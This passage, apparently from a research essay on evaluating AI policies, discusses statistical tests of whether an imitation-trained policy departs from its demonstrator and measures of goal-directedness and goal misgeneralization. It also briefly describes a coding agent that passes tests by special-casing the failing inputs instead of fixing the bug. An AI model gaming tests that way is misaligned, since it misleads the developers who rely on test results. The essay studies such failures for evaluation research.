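Model equality testing and AgentProv fail in the last column because they need at least two reference answers to the same prompt to measure how much the reference varies. The diffing agent needs a reference that can answer new prompts. Diff Mining needs the reference's logits, which a human doesn't have, so it can only compare a policy with an earlier version of that policy.

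A developer could still combine the methods. Diff Mining or a diffing agent, neither of which needs demonstrations, could compare the model before and after imitation training and suggest traits it has picked up. The developer could then score the policy's answers and the expert's for the most worrying trait and run the betting test on the scores. Judging by the toxicity and translation results, the test would take between 100 and 2,000 demonstrations that the policy hasn't seen, provided the prompts give the trait a chance to appear.

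## Does a detected difference mean a different goal?

Rejecting H₀ shows that the mouse acts differently from its demonstrator but not, by itself, that it seeks something other than the cheese. A policy trained on demonstrations can differ from its demonstrator for many reasons besides having a different goal. Similarly, a language model's output can change when a developer compresses its weights or runs it on different software, though neither has anything to do with goals.

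### Other explanations for a difference

The easiest explanation to check is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a policy's choices more or less random. A temperature of τ raises each action's probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the demonstrator goes left at a junction 80% of the time and the mouse has learned exactly this probability. At a temperature of 1, the mouse also goes left 80% of the time, but at 0.5 it does so 94% of the time. A test comparing 200 runs of each at a temperature of 0.5 for the mouse will almost always reject H₀, even though the difference comes only from the temperature.

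Demonstrations often come from several people. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) uses robot recordings from a collection made by six operators: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. On one task, about 62 demonstrations from the inexperienced operators were as useful as 40 from the experienced ones. A policy trained on everyone's recordings learns a mixture of their behavior, so it will differ from any single operator.

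A mixture can also produce routes that nobody demonstrated. Suppose one demonstrator turns left at two successive junctions and another turns right at both, with the paths rejoining before the second junction. A mouse that sees only the current junction learns to go each way half the time. In half of its runs it turns once each way, which neither demonstrator did. A test on single junctions finds no difference, but a test on whole routes rejects H₀. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) identifies a related problem in policies that turn random noise into actions. If the transformation is too smooth, it can't give much probability to widely separated actions without also producing some in between. If the demonstrations pass a pillar, some on the left and some on the right, the mouse may therefore sometimes run into it.

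The demonstrator may also have known something that the policy can't observe. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a perfectly trained imitator then averages over the missing information:

π(·|o) = E[ π_E(·|s) | o ]

where s is the full situation and o is the part of it that the imitator sees. In one of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the expert knows which end. The imitator starts in the middle, sees only the nearest squares, and moves left or right at random until it sees an end. If the cheese is ten squares away and the mouse sees one square in each direction, it needs about 91 steps on average, while the demonstrator needs 10. The mouse looks aimless, but it has learned all that it could. If the tester describes each situation only by what the mouse can see, the difference in single moves disappears,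 because the demonstrator also goes left in half of the situations that look like this.

Incompetence is harder to rule out. A mouse that seeks the corner will fail to reach cheese in an unusual place, but a mouse that seeks the cheese and gets lost on long routes may fail too, so both can disagree with the demonstrator in the same mazes.

The policy may even be better than its demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator takes a wrong turn at random in 10% of mazes, and the mouse never does because it always chooses the most probable route. With 100 runs of each, ten wrong turns against none give a p-value of 0.0015, so the test rejects H₀ even though the mouse is better. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found such an improvement in chess. They trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature close to zero.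 Choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote among players who make different mistakes. They also prove that an exact copy of the experts' average can't do better than the best expert if each expert is equally likely to have labeled any given input. In that setting, H₀ is false for every policy that surpasses all its demonstrators.

### Why the p-value is not enough

As Liu and Gandy noted, a test of exact equality rejects any imperfect copy if the sample is large enough. The random variation in the estimated MMD shrinks as the sample grows, but the true difference doesn't.

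Suppose the demonstrator goes left 80% of the time and the mouse 78%. With 1,000 runs of each, the p-value is typically about 0.3. With 10,000 it is about 0.0005, and with 100,000 it is below 10⁻²⁵, though the mouse hasn't changed. The estimated difference is more useful to a developer, who can compare its confidence interval with the largest difference they would accept. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval is about 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points.

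It also matters where the difference occurs. Suppose the demonstrator goes left in 80% of familiar mazes. A biased mouse might go left 2 percentage points less often than the demonstrator in every maze. A corner-seeking mouse might copy the demonstrator perfectly in 98% of mazes, but go right in the other 2%, where the cheese is on the left, the corner is on the right, and the demonstrator always goes left. Both mice then go left in 78% of familiar mazes, so a test on the pooled choices can't distinguish them. But if the cheese is on the left and the corner on the right in 20% of mazes after deployment, the biased mouse will still differ from the demonstrator by 2 percentage points, while the corner-seeking mouse will differ by 20.

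A difference concentrated in a few inputs doesn't prove that the goal is wrong. In the chess experiments, most of the improvement at low temperature also came from a small share of positions.

### Following up a rejection

After a rejection, the tester can find the inputs responsible, list possible explanations, and test them on new inputs. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, recommend studying AI agents in a similar way, based on how scientists study animals and people. They warn that reading a small sample of an agent's runs is unreliable and prone to confirmation bias.

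The witness function or a classifier's most confident predictions can point to the inputs responsible for a detected difference. The tester should then confirm any pattern in those inputs on data not used to find it.

If most of the disagreements occur when the cheese is away from the corner, the mouse may be seeking the corner. But it may instead be getting lost on the way to unfamiliar places, or be unable to see cheese that the demonstrator knew about. The table lists a check for each explanation in this section.

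| Explanation | What the tester does | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | Sets the temperature to 1 | The difference disappears |
| Several demonstrators | Has each demonstrator run the same maze several times | The mouse's choices match the mixture |
| Missing information | Puts the cheese in plain view | The mouse goes to the cheese |
| Incompetence | Puts the cheese nearby on an easy route | The mouse goes to the cheese |
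| Better than the demonstrator | Scores both on reaching the cheese | The mouse scores higher |
| Corner as the goal | Puts the cheese nearby in plain view, with the corner far away | The mouse leaves the cheese and runs to the corner |

In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) already collect repeated choices of this kind for training. They query the demonstrator several times from exactly the same observation, because ordinary recordings rarely contain the same observation twice.

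The tester should write down the predictions before running the new mazes. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse would leave nearby cheese 95% of the time and an incompetent mouse would leave it 20% of the time. If the mouse leaves the cheese in all five new mazes, this result is (0.95/0.2)⁵, or about 2,400, times more probable for a corner-seeking mouse than for an incompetent one. If an incompetent mouse would leave the cheese half the time, the ratio is only about 25, so making the cheese very easy to reach strengthens the test.

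Langosco and colleagues used new inputs in this way to separate color from shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Cherep and colleagues describe a tool that alters web pages before a shopping agent sees them, changing details such as a product's price or rating. The agents reacted to these changes far more strongly than human users did.

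### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also separate goal-directed behavior from incompetence with a general measure adapted from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ (the sequence of situations and actions in one run). One is that an agent produced it by choosing actions to achieve a goal. The other is that a device produced it by reacting to its input according to some rule, which may be partly random.

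The tester doesn't know which goal or which rule to consider, so the measure averages over many of each:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ|R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ|d) · η_dev(d)

R is a possible reward function, d is a possible device, and η is the probability that the tester gives to each before seeing the trajectory. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(agent|τ) = p_agt(τ) / ( p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ) )

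Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a policy getting low reward in an unfamiliar environment while p_agt is greater than p_dev, on average, for its trajectories. The same calculation also shows which goals are most likely, because the probability of a goal R given a trajectory τ is proportional to p_agt(τ|R) · η_agt(R).

In the grid world, an agent makes one of the best moves for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The analysis averages over all values of ε. A device has a preferred move for each combination of its last move and the type of square ahead.

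A short run may not be enough to recognize an agent. Suppose a mouse takes ten steps to the end of a dead-end corridor in a maze with 300 squares, any of which could be its goal. If its goal is the last square, all ten moves are the best available, and averaging (1 − ε)¹⁰ over ε gives a probability of 1/11. Multiplying by the prior of 1/300 gives about 0.0003. By Orseau and colleagues' formula, the device mixture gives the same run a probability of about 0.0035, because continuing straight ahead also explains it. The device explanation is more than ten times as probable, even if the mouse was heading for something in the last square. The agent explanation becomes relatively more probable when the mouse makes turns that depend on where the goal is and not just on the square ahead.

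Langosco and colleagues tried the measure on four kinds of trajectory in a 20 × 20 grid. They imagined a policy trained with the goal always in the same square.

| Trajectory | How the researchers generated it | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar goal | Shortest path to the usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Goal moved, shortest path to the usual square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
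| Capability failure | New start, 50 random moves unless it meets the memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | Goal moved, shortest path to its new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower −log p means a better explanation of the trajectory. In the goal misgeneralization case, the trajectory is several million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The robust policy also counts as an agent, so the tester still needs the reward or the inferred goal to distinguish it from the misgeneralizing policy.

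These are easy cases, because the researchers generated the trajectories by rule instead of taking them from trained networks, and few real policies fail by moving at random. Orseau and colleagues found that the measure tolerates some inefficiency. It still classified a trajectory as an agent's when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. But the result depends on which explanations the tester includes. For a trajectory that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the measure strongly favored the agent explanation when agents could change their goal during a run, but favored the device explanation when they couldn't.

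Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

For language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

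goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score)

Everitt and colleagues estimate the achievable score by testing the necessary skills separately. Suppose a mouse that moves at random finds the cheese 10% of the time, our mouse's skills should let it succeed 70% of the time, and it actually succeeds 40% of the time. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible improvement over random movement, so incompetence explains only part of its failures. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. For example, when a model had to build a tall tower from blocks, it usually measured each block fewer times than when measuring was the whole task. A low value doesn't show that a model has another goal, because the model may just stop too soon.

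### Can behavior identify a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They give the example of a mouse that runs to some cheese. Its goal might be to get that piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or save it for later, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a detail to a goal often gives another goal that fits the same behavior. Goals are harder to identify when there is a second mouse. If the second mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and an observer can't tell which without knowing what it expects the first mouse to do.

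*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) adds that every system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° behaves exactly as if that were its goal. Orseau and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they call their result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure describes how well a formal model fits a system and doesn't reveal an underlying property of it.

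*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can learn from an AI system's behavior. It assumes that the system knows the effects of its actions in familiar conditions and chooses the best action according to its model of the world. Even then, two world models can fit all the data but favor different actions after someone changes the environment. The observer can rule out an action only if its best possible result is worse than another action's worst possible result.

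Suppose a maze has a door that is open 90% of the time, and someone then wedges it open. When the door was open, going left led to the cheese 95% of the time and going right 5%. The observer doesn't know what the mouse expects in the 10% of cases where the door would otherwise have been closed, but the mouse's estimate of the chance of finding the cheese must be at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, for going left and at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 14.5%, for going right. The observer can therefore predict that the mouse won't go right. If the door had been open only 40% of the time, the limits would be 38% and 62%, and the observer couldn't rule out either direction.

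The same reasoning gives almost no information about what happens when someone moves the cheese. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of familiar mazes, the observer knows nothing about what the mouse expects in the other 99% of cases after the move. The calculation also assumes that the mouse seeks the cheese. Bellot and colleagues show that if the mouse has a proxy goal, the observer can predict nothing without assuming something about how closely the proxy follows the intended goal.

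### Predicting behavior without naming a goal

A tester can accept most of these objections and still use the results. The statement "this mouse runs to the corner in 95% of mazes with the cheese elsewhere" is a prediction about behavior in a specified kind of maze, and it can be true whether or not the mouse has a goal in any deeper sense. A developer needs to know how often this happens before relying on the mouse. Whether the mouse seeks one particular piece of cheese or any piece matters only if it will meet mazes where the two lead to different behavior, and the tester can then try those mazes.

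Cherep and colleagues define behavioral tests similarly. Two coding agents may pass the same software tests even though one fixed the bug and the other wrote special code for the failing cases. A behavioral test therefore has to measure something other than the success rate, such as how each agent changed the code. The tester must define the property of interest but doesn't have to determine either agent's goal.

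Rajcic and Søgaard are open to measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather watch agents interact in realistic simulations, but they admit that a simulation may stop being relevant because people's use of AI agents keeps changing. A list of named inputs may also go out of date.

### Evidence from inside the network

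Arghal and colleagues argue that behavior alone isn't enough to identify an agent's goal, because the agent may be acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. They trained a small network, called a probe, to decode a map of the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. It identified the contents of about 70% of squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal.

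Some wrong moves would be right on the decoded map by chance, because there are only four directions to choose from. The model's moves also fit the real maze slightly better than the decoded map on average, so the probe doesn't recover everything the model uses. When the researchers altered activations to change the position of the model or the goal on the internal map, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. It therefore remains uncertain whether the decoded map guides the moves.

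Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can read goals from a network, because different networks may pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to recognize the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence against probes like the one Arghal and colleagues used, because those probes use the activations of a single network. Raw weights are hard to compare across separately trained networks, which can arrange the same computation in many ways. Running each small network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned.

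A tester should treat a goal inferred from a network's internals as a hypothesis and check it on new inputs. The CoinRun agent had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and that the presence of a coin made no significant difference. The experiment with the permeable wall showed that the agent was not seeking the wall, although the critic's estimates alone would have suggested that it was.
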